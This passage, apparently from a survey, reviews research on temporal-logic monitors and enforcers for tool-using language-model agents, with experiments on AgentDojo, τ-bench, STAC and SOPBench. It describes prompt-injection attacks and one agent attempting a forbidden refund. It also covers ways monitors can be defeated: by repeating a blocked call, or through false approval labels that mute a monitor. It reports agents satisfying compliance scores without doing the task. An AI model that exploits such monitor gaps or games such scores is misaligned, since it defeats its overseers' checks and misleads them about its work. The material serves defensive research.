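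Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate each one five times. They judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand, because an English sentence often has several reasonable translations. They conclude that such models are becoming useful assistants for this work, with a person still checking the result. They also cite much weaker results for CTL from an earlier project, NL2CTL, in which a specially trained model translated 46.4% of requirements correctly and a general model given a few examples managed 2%. The specially trained model was T5-Large, which is tiny by current standards, so these figures probably understate what newer models can do.

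CaMeLoT limits the possible errors by not letting the language model write formulas. The model fills in a typed obligation, which names one of the ten templates and the tools involved. Ordinary code then rejects unknown tools and produces the CTL formula. Nikolaou and colleagues compared this with asking models to write CTL directly.

| Method | Formulas with valid syntax and known names |
|---|---|
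| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 182 of 655 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 574 of 612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 551 of 554 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 493 of 494 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, typed obligations | 182 of 182 |

The typed method helps users of the weakest model most and makes almost no difference to validity for Claude Haiku 4.5. The test also checks only syntax, so a formula can pass and still state the wrong rule, like the password rule that omits the condition.

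Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to checking the meaning of the extracted rules. For each of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, they compared the actions that the rules required with those in the known solution. The two sets matched exactly on 85 tasks, and on three more the rules correctly treated an action as conditional. This shows that the model usually identifies the right actions, but not that it puts them in the right order or attaches the right conditions.

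Automatic checks can catch some faulty rules before anyone uses them. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into rules for individual tool calls and compares every draft rule with the list of tools and their arguments. This check repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. Nine referred to an argument that their tool doesn't have, so they would have blocked that tool permanently. The check takes milliseconds, but it doesn't compare the rules with the policy text, so it can't detect a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning.

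Translating the plan as well as the rule adds another source of error. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to turn an English plan into both a finite model and an LTL formula, usually F goal ("the plan eventually reaches its goal"). The model checker NuSMV then decided whether the plan was valid. The researchers compared NuSMV's verdicts with the correct answers and with the answers the same language model gave when asked directly whether the plan was valid.

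| Language model | Accuracy when asked directly | Accuracy with model checking | No verdict from model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.37% | 52.06% | 34.61% |
| GPT-5 | 99.59% | 95.89% | 6.87% |

The accuracy with model checking excludes plans that received no verdict. Counting those as errors would lower GPT-5's figure to about 89%. Adding a formal check therefore made both language models less accurate on this task. NuSMV reliably checks the model it receives, but a faulty translation produces the wrong model. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan.

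CaMeLoT avoids this problem because ordinary code builds the model from the same program the agent will run. If Ramani and colleagues' method finds a plan valid, an auditor still has to compare the translation with the original.

### Checking the neural network itself

All these methods check what a language model has written, not the model itself. Researchers can instead prove that a very small neural network will follow a rule in every situation covered by a mathematical model of its surroundings.

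Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, did this for agents that balance a pole on a cart, swing up a pendulum or land a simulated spacecraft. The agents' neural networks have a memory of earlier observations. Their calculations are linear except in units that output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged. The method describes each of these units with linear equations and an on-or-off variable, and the physics in a similar way. A solver then searches for a combination of starting conditions and outside disturbances that breaks the rule within a given number of steps.

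The largest network had two recurrent layers of 32 units. Over ten steps, that gives up to 640 on-or-off variables and 2⁶⁴⁰ combinations, although the solver can rule out most of them early. Checking the spacecraft's angle at the tenth step took 396 to 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the best earlier method. In a test with several agents, the checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

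Rules without a time limit are undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle all of them. Some can still be proved with an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If the pole is balanced in every state of such a set, it will stay balanced forever. Hosseini and colleagues found such a set for a network with two layers of 16 units in under 12 seconds. For a network with one layer of 32 units, the search exceeded their 10,000-second cutoff on two of the four balance limits they tried.

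CTL rules without a time limit are undecidable for such agents too, so researchers have used bounded CTL, which looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. One test covered an aircraft collision-warning system made up of nine neural networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. The checks looked up to ten steps ahead. Because the pilot could react to each warning in up to three ways, there could be up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths from each starting state. For most starting conditions, the checks took far less than an hour.

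Nobody can currently extend these proofs to a large language model. The model has hundreds of thousands of units or more and reuses them for every word it generates, so one short plan would require many millions of variables. Its attention mechanism also multiplies values by each other, which linear equations can only approximate. Even a much faster solver would need equations that describe the agent's surroundings. A page of equations can describe a pole on a cart, but no comparable equations exist for a customer's next email or a manager's decision to approve a deletion.

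## Experiments with monitors on working agents

A monitor can check each action as an agent takes it, which is useful because nobody can prove in advance how a language model will react to a customer's next email. Researchers have tried this on agents in simulated shops, airlines, kitchens and delivery firms. Applying the formulas proved easier than getting the labels right or stopping violations without also stopping the agent from doing its job.

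### A model labels the events and a monitor checks their order

The simplest way to look for violations is to show a language model, called a judge, the rules and the run and ask it what went wrong. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents a method called TRAC, which divides the work between a language model and a monitor. The language model decides only which atomic propositions hold at each step. The monitor then does the temporal reasoning by formula progression, rewriting the formula after each event into what the rest of the run still has to satisfy.

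Their example formula, F(pickup ∧ X F putdown), means that the agent picks something up and puts it down at some later step. A short run might go as follows.

| Step | Action | Label | What remains to be satisfied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive to the depot | none | F(pickup ∧ X F putdown) | inconclusive |
| 2 | Load the parcel | pickup | F putdown | inconclusive |
| 3 | Drive to the shop | none | F putdown | inconclusive |
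| 4 | Unload the parcel | putdown | true | satisfied |

At step 2, progression first produces "F putdown, or F(pickup ∧ X F putdown)". Any run that satisfies the second half also satisfies the first, so the monitor can drop the second half and store only "F putdown" from then on, however long the drive takes.

TRAC also keeps a witness, the list of steps at which the formula changed, which here are steps 2 and 4. For P1 (no deletion before an approval), the witness is incomplete. On the ordinary run, only the approval at e4 changes the formula, so the witness omits e1 to e3, even though the proof also depends on there being no deletion in those steps.

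For the experiments, Alamdari and colleagues used a version that returns to the original formula after each final verdict, so it can count several violations. This reset can change what a rule means. On the ordinary run, the approval at e4 satisfies P1, and the monitor starts again and reports a violation at e5 because no approval has arrived since the reset. The false alarm disappears if the label describes a lasting state ("an approval exists") instead of a moment ("an approval arrives now").

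### Results against judges

The test logs came from language-model agents in three simulated environments. The agent plans the delivery of 20 packages in Trucks, cooks a meal in TextWorld, and takes measurements with a thermometer in ScienceWorld. The agents were given the rules but sometimes broke them. One Trucks rule requires package 3 to arrive before package 2, and a TextWorld rule allows the agent to take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps.

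Alamdari and colleagues scored each method over 40 runs with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a method's findings that are correct) and recall (the share of all correct findings that the method makes). TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the labeller, it matched or beat much larger models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving some judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their scores, so their main difficulty was temporal reasoning rather than reading individual events.

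The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the "correct" findings came from TRAC itself, run with labels from hand-written code. TRAC can therefore lose points only through wrong labels. A judge loses points whenever it counts violations differently from TRAC, for example because it doesn't follow the reset convention.

A second experiment isolated the temporal reasoning. It used artificial runs of random observations with obvious labels, such as a red oval next to a deer. The simple rule required A to occur and B to occur later. The complex rule allowed 16 different sequences of events, arranged as a branching tree. Half of the runs satisfied the rule, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

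| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models declined from about 10 steps and fell to near chance, while the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models declined too |
| Number of rules to check at once, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models declined clearly | The strongest models declined too |
| Number of objects described at each step | Smaller models declined, while the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models declined too |

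More precise English did not reliably help, and neither did adding the LTL formula to the prompt.

The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may handle longer runs and harder rules. They also had to answer without tools. A judge that can write and run a short search program doesn't have to track a thousand steps itself, but it then divides the work much as TRAC does.

### Predicting a violation and stepping in

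A monitor can also act before a violation happens. At each step, Alamdari and colleagues had the agent generate several possible versions of its next three steps and ran the monitor on each. The share that broke a rule served as an estimate of the risk. If it passed a threshold, the system intervened in one of three ways:

- It generated five candidate actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
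- It added the remaining formula to the prompt, in English, and told the agent to comply.
- It took the next action from a copy of the model that had instructions to follow the rules but no task.

Each method ran 40 times in each environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations, and the agents' task scores did not fall significantly. However, no intervention worked best everywhere, so an operator would have to test which one suits a given agent. The team chose models that break rules fairly often, and the interventions would help stronger models less.

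The agent generates all three predicted steps without waiting for replies from its environment, so the prediction can miss violations that depend on those replies. For example, a deletion might break a rule only if the approval service returns "no", and the predicted steps would not include that reply.

### Scoring a procedure

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, do without a language model as labeller. Their rules refer to recorded tool calls, each with a name, arguments, a result and a position in the run. The rules are also first-order. For example,

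∀x ∈ numbers. CalledWith(tool_b, {i: x})

means that for every number x in a list taken from the run, the agent called tool_b with x as its argument i. The checker substitutes each number for x and tests the resulting rules one by one. If the list is empty, the rule holds automatically.

Two of the language's definitions could cause problems for anyone reusing it. Before(approve, delete) compares only the first call to each tool, so one approval covers all later deletions, as in P1. Unlike P1, it is false if either call never occurs, so an agent that deletes nothing breaks the rule. The proposition "the agent calls this tool", as formally defined, refers to the whole run wherever it appears in a formula, so G(search → F cite) would hold even if the only citation came before the search. The benchmark largely avoids these problems because it derives its rules from a correct run and uses ready-made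 order predicates instead of nested temporal operators.

The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Rules about the full sequence of calls have weight 4. Rules about the order of two calls or how often a call occurs have weight 3. Rules about choosing the right branch have weight 2, rules about arguments given in the request have weight 1.5, and rules about exact arguments, including computed values, have weight 1.

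A simplified procedure for erasing record 17 could have four rules.

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Look up the record, request approval, delete it and send a notice, in that order | 4 |
| Request approval before the deletion | 3 |
| Delete exactly once | 3 |
| Delete record 17 | 1.5 |

An agent that deletes the record before requesting approval breaks the first two rules and scores 1 − 7/11.5 = 0.39. An agent that follows every step but deletes record 12 breaks only the last rule and scores 1 − 1.5/11.5 = 0.87. The score measures how much of the procedure the agent followed and does not account for the damage it did.

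### Blocking a call with a warning

The same rules can block calls during a run. Before each call is executed, AgentLTL adds it to the run so far and checks the rules that a finite run can definitely break. If the call breaks one, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives a warning. But if the agent immediately repeats the call, AgentLTL treats the repeat as a deliberate override and lets it through, so an agent could delete a record without approval by making the same call twice in a row. In the tests, models repeated the call in only about 2% of some 135,000 blocked calls.

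Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of multi-step arithmetic task, with 360 runs per model and setting. The tools had meaningless names such as tool_a, so the models could not guess what to do and had to follow the instructions.

| Model | Compliance score, without → with blocking | Correct answers, without → with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 → 0.72 | 33% → 30% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 → 0.96 | 51% → 91% |
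| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 → 0.83 | 43% → 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 → 0.87 | 56% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 → 0.90 | 99% → 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 → 0.82 | 94% → 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 83% → 77% |

Correct answers rose by 2 percentage points on average because two models made large gains. The other five gave fewer correct answers. In these figures, only two of the seven models improved on both measures, although Elkoussy and Perez write that blocking helps most models on both.

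The rules are a likely reason for the losses. Each set came from one correct run, so it also ruled out other orders of calls that lead to the same answer. Without blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the full sequence of calls. Blocking pushed the model away from a method that worked. Such losses may be acceptable when the order of calls matters for safety, but these tools only did arithmetic.

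In a stricter setting, the system ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. All seven models then gave fewer correct answers, and their average accuracy fell from 65% to 52%.

### Training on the score

Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning on 300 simplified tasks. Half of the reward depended on compliance, a quarter on the answer, and a quarter on how closely the calls matched those of a correct run.

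| Test | Compliance score, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark (360 runs) | 0.56 → 0.78 | 13% → 57% |
| Kinds of task not used in training (39) | 0.63 → 0.80 | 8% → 46% |
| Unfamiliar tool names (39) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 23% → 62% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The gains on new tasks and new tool names suggest that the model learned to follow procedures and did not just memorise sequences.

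Training a model on a score can also make the score a worse measure, because the model may learn to raise it without behaving better. Elkoussy and Perez argue that this did not happen, because correct answers and similarity to the correct run rose along with compliance. But the reward included both of these measures, so we would expect them to rise anyway.

Qwen3-4B's compliance score after training doesn't appear inflated relative to its accuracy. The trained model had a compliance score of 0.78 and 57% correct answers, while Gemma-4-31B, which had no such training, had 0.79 and 51%. This comparison rules out only large inflation, because the relation between compliance and accuracy varies widely from model to model.

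Two other results show that a model can sometimes satisfy the rules without doing the task. On one kind of task with nested loops, the untrained model had a compliance score of 0.96 because, Elkoussy and Perez explain, its short runs satisfied the rules without carrying out the loops. After training, the model attempted the loops and failed, and its score fell to 0.56. Training made the model less reliant on this loophole, but different training could teach a model to exploit it.

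The second result comes from questions about software code, where a rule required every file or function named in the answer to appear in something the agent had read. A stricter prompt told the models to follow this rule or refuse to answer. For Gemma-4-31B, correct answers that satisfied the rule rose from 0% to 3.4%, but incorrect answers that satisfied it rose from 1.6% to 9.7%. Most of these incorrect answers were refusals, which satisfy the rule automatically because they name no files or functions.

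A better test would be to train a model on compliance alone and then check it against rules that were not part of the reward. Until someone does this, an organisation that trains on a compliance score should keep some rules out of training and audit with those.

### Checking each call with a solver

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed Agent-C, a system that never lets an agent override a rule, in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. A developer writes rules such as "before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up the user's ID, and that user must own the order". Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic and checks each tool call before it runs, using an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

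1. The language model generates the name of a tool and its arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C reads any facts the rules need from the tools, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the run so far and asks the solver whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules.
4. If the answer is yes, the tool runs.
5. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a set number of failures, it records an error for the model to read.

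Step 3 blocks exactly the calls that would make the three-valued verdict "violated". Agent-C also rejects a call if the solver can't decide. With open-weight models, Agent-C can return to an earlier point in the generated text and continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C regenerates the whole call.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C accepts keeps the run compliant, and that every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules. The proofs do not guarantee that every run ends normally. For example, if a rule requires the agent to close each file it opens and the agent stops before closing one, Agent-C ends the run with an error and the file stays open.

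The proof also assumes that the rules are right, that the facts from the tools are accurate, and that no other process changes the tools' data. In a real shop, an employee could easily break the last assumption by changing an order between the check and the call. The guarantee covers only what the rules state. Under the shop's policy, the agent identifies a customer by looking up an ID by email address, or by name and postcode. Someone who knows another customer's email address could pass this check without breaking any rule.

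The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. For each setting, the team added 17 attacks in which the user asks for something the policy forbids.

| Model | Runs that followed the policy, without → with Agent-C | Utility, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

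Agent-C also prevented all the attacks. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful actions in more than 20% of the retail attacks, even though its instructions contained the policy. In one case, a user demanded that a credit card payment be refunded to a PayPal account, and the model tried to do it.

The 100% figures are expected from the proof, so the utility figures are more informative. Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes while following the policy, and a task completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure. The increase in utility doesn't show that Agent-C helps agents complete more tasks overall, because part of it may come from tasks that the unrestricted agent completed by breaking rules.

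The differences were larger for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B. Its utility on the retail tasks was 26% without any guard, 53% with Agent-C, and 37% with AgentSpec, which uses hand-written trigger rules. With DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each call, utility was 10%, so this guard made the agent less useful than having none.

### Contracts for the agent and its environment

When an agent makes an unauthorised refund, the fault may lie with the agent or with the service that gave it wrong information. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses contracts to distinguish these cases. Each contract has an assumption about what the environment must provide and a guarantee about what the agent must then do, both written as LTL formulas over finite traces. For example, the assumption could be that the policy service returns valid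 authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent stays within the authorised limit. The monitor checks them separately, so its report shows which one failed.

In one example from the ContrAgent system, the guarantee requires an approval before any refund and limits refunds to 42 dollars. If the agent has an approval but tries to refund 50 dollars, ContrAgent blocks the call and explains why. It also reminds the agent of unfinished duties, such as a confirmation it still has to send, before the session ends.

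The formulas still need careful review. Another of their example rules is that after reading untrusted content, the agent needs a new confirmation before it sends anything. The formula given for it is

(¬send U reconfirm) ∨ G ¬send

which has the same form as P1 and does not mention reading. An agent could get a confirmation, then read a malicious email and send out data without breaking it. The formula G(read → (¬send) W reconfirm) would require a confirmation after the reading.

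The live test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures. The test had 40 tasks in each of seven areas, including banking, healthcare and hotels, and the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks on which the forbidden action was prevented.

| Method | Success | Safety | Typical extra time per task |
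|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The contracts prevented almost all forbidden actions and barely lowered the success rate, except in healthcare, where it fell from 90% to 83% because the agent sometimes gave up after a blocked call when it could have tried again. The advantage over putting the procedure in the prompt was larger for long procedures. On tasks with ten or more conditions, the agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks with the procedure in its prompt and 100% under the contracts.

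With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety stayed at 98% under the contracts but fell from 94% to 45% with the prompt alone. The contracts can stop a weak model from taking forbidden actions, but they don't make up for its lower ability at the task, and success under them fell from 90% to 68%.

Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from the benchmark's own structured procedures, so the test shows how well enforcement works once accurate rules exist, not how well the method would work with an ordinary policy document. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for the system.

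### Comparing the studies

| Study | Who labels the events | What the monitor does | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alamdari and colleagues | A language model, or hand-written code | Reports, and in a second version predicts and intervenes | No significant loss of task score |
| Elkoussy and Perez | Code that reads tool calls | Scores, warns, blocks or ends the run | With warnings, from 23 points lower to 40 points higher |
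| Kamath and colleagues | Code that reads tool calls and the tools' data | Blocks and has the model try again | 3 to 5 points higher for two leading models, counting only compliant successes |
| Xiao and colleagues | Code that reads tool calls, results and messages | Blocks and explains | 1 point lower |

Each study defines success differently, so the last column can't be used to rank the systems. Elkoussy and Perez count a correct answer even if the agent broke the rules, while Kamath and colleagues don't. Xiao and colleagues count only tasks that the policy permits.

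The studies agree on what makes intervention disruptive. Ending a run is worse than explaining the problem and letting the agent continue, and rules that prescribe one exact sequence can block methods that work. A language model that checks every call may refuse so many that the agent becomes nearly useless. Even an accurate monitor can keep the agent from finishing if the rules permit no way to do so, as in some of the simulated missions of Kekatos and colleagues.

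### How a wrong label becomes a final verdict

The proof that TRAC's verdicts are correct assumes a perfect labeller. The language models that Alamdari and colleagues tested were not perfect.

| Environment | Share of correct labels |
|---|---|
| Trucks | 77% to 79% |
| TextWorld | 87% for the smallest model, 98% to 99% for the others |
| ScienceWorld | 98% to 99% |

In Trucks, more than one label in five was wrong, and larger models did only slightly better than the smallest. One possible reason is that the prompt asked about a single action, while a proposition such as "this loading area is free" depends on earlier actions. TRAC still beat the judges there, partly because many wrong labels don't affect any verdict.

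Other labelling errors settle the verdict permanently. If the labeller marks the agent's request at e3 as an approval, progression turns P1 into "true". The reviewer then refuses at e4, and the agent deletes the record anyway at e5. The monitor still reports "satisfied" because that verdict is final, and its report does not show that the verdict rests on a misread sentence.

Each kind of error has a different effect on P1.

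| Wrong label | Effect |
|---|---|
| An approval that did not happen | "Satisfied" for good, so the monitor misses every unapproved deletion after it |
| A missed approval | "Violated" at the next deletion, although it was approved |
| A deletion that did not happen, before any approval | "Violated" for good |
| A missed deletion | The monitor misses this deletion but can still catch a later one |

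Small error rates add up over a long run. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks 1% of events as approvals, with each error independent of the others. If the agent makes an unapproved deletion after 100 events, the chance that at least one false approval came before it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the monitor would miss most such violations. A rule that requires a fresh approval for every deletion reduces this problem, because a false approval then covers only one deletion.

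If the monitor also intervenes, a wrong label changes the run. If the monitor misses an approval, it can block a legitimate deletion, and the agent may then give up or try something else. The log then shows only the altered run. To find the mistake later, an auditor needs the blocked call, the labels behind the decision and the original text.

Reading labels from tool calls avoids most misreadings. On recorded runs from SOPBench, Xiao and colleagues found that correcting the most influential label hardly increased the number of violations detected, so missing rules were the larger problem there. But a language model or a person still has to label an approval given in an ordinary email. A reviewer can find false approvals with little effort by checking only the events at which the formula changed. This check won't find missed approvals, because an approval that the labeller overlooked leaves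 the formula unchanged.

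## Replays of recorded runs

In the live experiments, the researchers controlled the agent's tools and could record whatever their rules needed. An auditor usually has to work with a log that someone else kept for another purpose. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested temporal rules on logs of this kind. They took runs that three public benchmarks had already published and replayed them through an existing monitor, MonPoly, without running any agent. (Kekatos also led the study of simulated military agents described earlier.)

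A replay checks every rule against the same recorded behaviour, so differences in their results can't come from the randomness of the language model. But a replay can't show what the agent would have done if a monitor had blocked one of its calls.

### From a recorded run to an alarm

| Benchmark | Content | Runs in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, most with a prompt injection | 6,680 attacked runs, of which 1,931 attacks succeeded, and 123 benign runs |
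| STAC | Chains of calls that each look harmless, followed by a harmful last step | 483, all attacks |
| R-Judge | Agent records from many areas | 301 unsafe and 270 safe |

The AgentDojo runs in the main test came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the number of successful attacks is weak evidence about current agents. The runs are useful here for showing what a monitor can find in such logs.

The replay has five steps.

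1. A script extracts the tool calls from each run.
2. It labels each call by searching the tool's name for keywords. A name containing "delete" or "cancel" counts as a destructive action, and one containing "approve" or "confirm" counts as an approval. Names that begin with "get", "list" or "read" receive no label.
3. It writes the labelled events to a log and drops the rest.
4. MonPoly checks the log against the rules. It accepts first-order temporal logic with optional time limits on the operators.
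5. The script compares the alarms with the benchmark's own record of which runs were attacks.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each of which requires an approval before a certain kind of risky action. In the notation used here, the rule for destructive actions is

G ∀a. (destructive(a) → O approved(a))

The other four rules cover switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating a device.

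In STAC's chain 395, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The script labels the third call "approval" and the fourth "destructive", so the rule holds and MonPoly reports no violation. In chain 0, the log contains one labelled event, a data export with no approval before it, and MonPoly reports a violation.

The rule did not flag chain 395, which is a miss because STAC contains only attacks. The label "approval" means that the agent called a tool with "confirm" in its name, whether or not a person agreed to anything. The rule is also weaker on STAC because the variable a stands for the whole chain instead of the record. Any approval in a chain therefore covers every later action in it, so this version would pass variant B, where the approval is for the wrong record.

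### What the general rules caught

| Runs | Runs with an alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Benign AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC chains, alarm at the harmful step | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The STAC figure means little alone, because the benchmark has no benign runs and a monitor that raised an alarm at every call would score 100%.

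AgentDojo has few benign runs, so the 95% confidence interval for their alarm rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. Even the lower end would be a problem in practice. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, then in 100,000 runs the rules would catch about 70 of the 100 attacks and raise about 29,300 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 420 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suited to selecting runs for human review, not to blocking calls, though at that rate of attacks even the review would be a lot of work.

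The pattern is similar for other models. Across the 22 models whose undefended runs AgentDojo publishes, the rules caught 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and flagged 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs.

Most of the 136 STAC chains that the rules missed end in an action outside the five kinds, such as a change to a calendar or a spam filter. More rules could cover those actions. The misses on R-Judge are harder to fix, because most of its unsafe records are unsafe because of what the agent wrote, such as false information or bad advice, which no rule about the order of tool calls can detect.

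A bug in the monitor is unlikely to explain these results. MonPoly raised exactly the same 347 alarms on STAC as its formally verified counterpart, VeriMon, and as DejaVu, which a separate team built with a different algorithm. But all three read the same labelled events, so none of them could have detected that the "approval" in chain 395 was doubtful. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second in at most about 14 megabytes of memory, so computing power isn't an obstacle.

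### Rules about approvals in logs without approvals

Kekatos and colleagues blame the logs for the false alarms. By tool name, they found an approval in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, in 6 of the 483 STAC chains and in 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. If a log never contains an approval, O approved(a) is false at every event, and the rule for destructive actions shrinks to

G ∀a. ¬destructive(a)

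or, in words, "never take a destructive action". A keyword filter with no temporal logic would reach the same verdicts. Such a filter can't separate attacks from ordinary work, because people also ask their agents to pay bills and send emails. The results for the four areas of AgentDojo follow from how often ordinary tasks involve risky kinds of action.

| Area | Successful attacks with an alarm | Benign runs with an alarm |
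|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The three benchmarks record the order of the calls but not their times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own short logs to test rules with time limits. Under a rule that a data export needs consent from the last 24 hours, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after the consent and rejected one 48 hours after it. These tests show that the logic and the monitor can handle such rules, but they don't measure how often agents break them.

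The approvals are missing because of how the benchmarks work. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything and a better script would find no approvals. In STAC, users send 2.6 messages per chain on average. A strict search of those messages found permission in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3 of them.

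For comparison, the team searched 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, the simulated customer-service conversations that Kamath and colleagues also used. Its policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, and users send about seven messages per run. In 1,039 runs (52.5%), the user gave explicit permission before the change, each time in reply to an agent message that contained no tool call. The share ranged from 46.5% to 65.4% across airline and shop tasks and both models. Agent logs can therefore contain approvals if the setting allows them.

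The deletion rule would be meaningful on such runs, though not with the script above, because none of τ-bench's 26 tools has a name that suggests an approval. Something would have to label the users' messages accurately. A change occurs in 88.7% of the τ-bench runs, so about 41% of those contain no permission that the search recognised. The agent may have skipped the confirmation in some of them, and in others the user may have agreed in words that the search missed. A monitor would raise an alarm in both cases. τ-bench also has no attacks, so it can't show how many the rule would catch.

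### Payments to known payees

AgentDojo's logs do contain some history that a rule can use. In two of its banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the benign run, it pays a supplier who already appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, it pays an account number that appears only in the text of an email. A filter that looks only at the kind of action treats the two payments alike, but a first-order rule can tell them apart:

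G ∀p. (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))

In words, the agent pays p only if p appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account's data. Kekatos and colleagues compared this rule with the general rule that every payment needs an approval. They also tried a similar email rule that allows only recipients from the user's directory.

| Rule (GPT-4o runs) | Successful attacks with an alarm | Benign runs with an alarm |
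|---|---|---|
| Any payment needs an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payments only to known payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any export needs an approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Emails only to known contacts | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule lowered detection by about nine percentage points and removed nearly half of the false alarms. The attacks it no longer caught were presumably payments to people already in the account's history. The remaining false alarms are harder to remove, since paying someone for the first time is ordinary. A rule could accept a new payee after an explicit approval, but these logs contain no such approvals.

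There were only 25 benign banking runs, so the drop from 44.0% to 24.0% is a drop from 11 runs to 6. In a larger set of 700 benign banking runs from many models, the payee rule removed 75 alarms, or about 11 percentage points. The median drop for a single model was 8 points and the largest was 24, so GPT-4o's 20-point drop is near the top of the range. The team also reports a tiny p-value for the larger set, but this adds little because the payee rule can only remove alarms, so the test could not have favoured the general rule.

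An operator would run several rules at once, which makes the gain even smaller. With all five rules active in all four areas, the two refinements lowered the share of benign runs with an alarm from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection fell only from 69.9% to 69.4%. Many runs that no longer broke the payment rule still broke another rule.

### Testing the labels

Labels read from tool names are easy to check. Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand, without looking at which runs had raised alarms, and compared their labels with the keyword script's. The script's main label matched theirs for 47 of the 54 names (87.0%). Of the risk labels the script assigned, 90% were right, and it assigned 84% of those it should have.

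They then replayed the AgentDojo runs with the hand-made labels for those tools. Detection rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, but the share of benign runs with an alarm also rose, from 29.3% to 43.9%, because the script had overlooked some risky tools that agents also use for ordinary tasks. An attack was 2.4 times as likely as a benign run to raise an alarm with the script's labels, but only 1.8 times as likely with the corrected ones, so the more accurate labels made an alarm less informative. This supports the diagnosis that the missing approvals matter more than the labelling errors.

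The script's list of approval keywords initially included "ack", meant for "acknowledge", which also matches the end of "slack". Adding or removing a Slack user therefore counted as an approval. This happened in 595 calls, and each suppressed every later alarm in its run. After the team corrected this and a related error, detection on the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. The team found the mistake only after first measuring the results, and it published both sets of figures.

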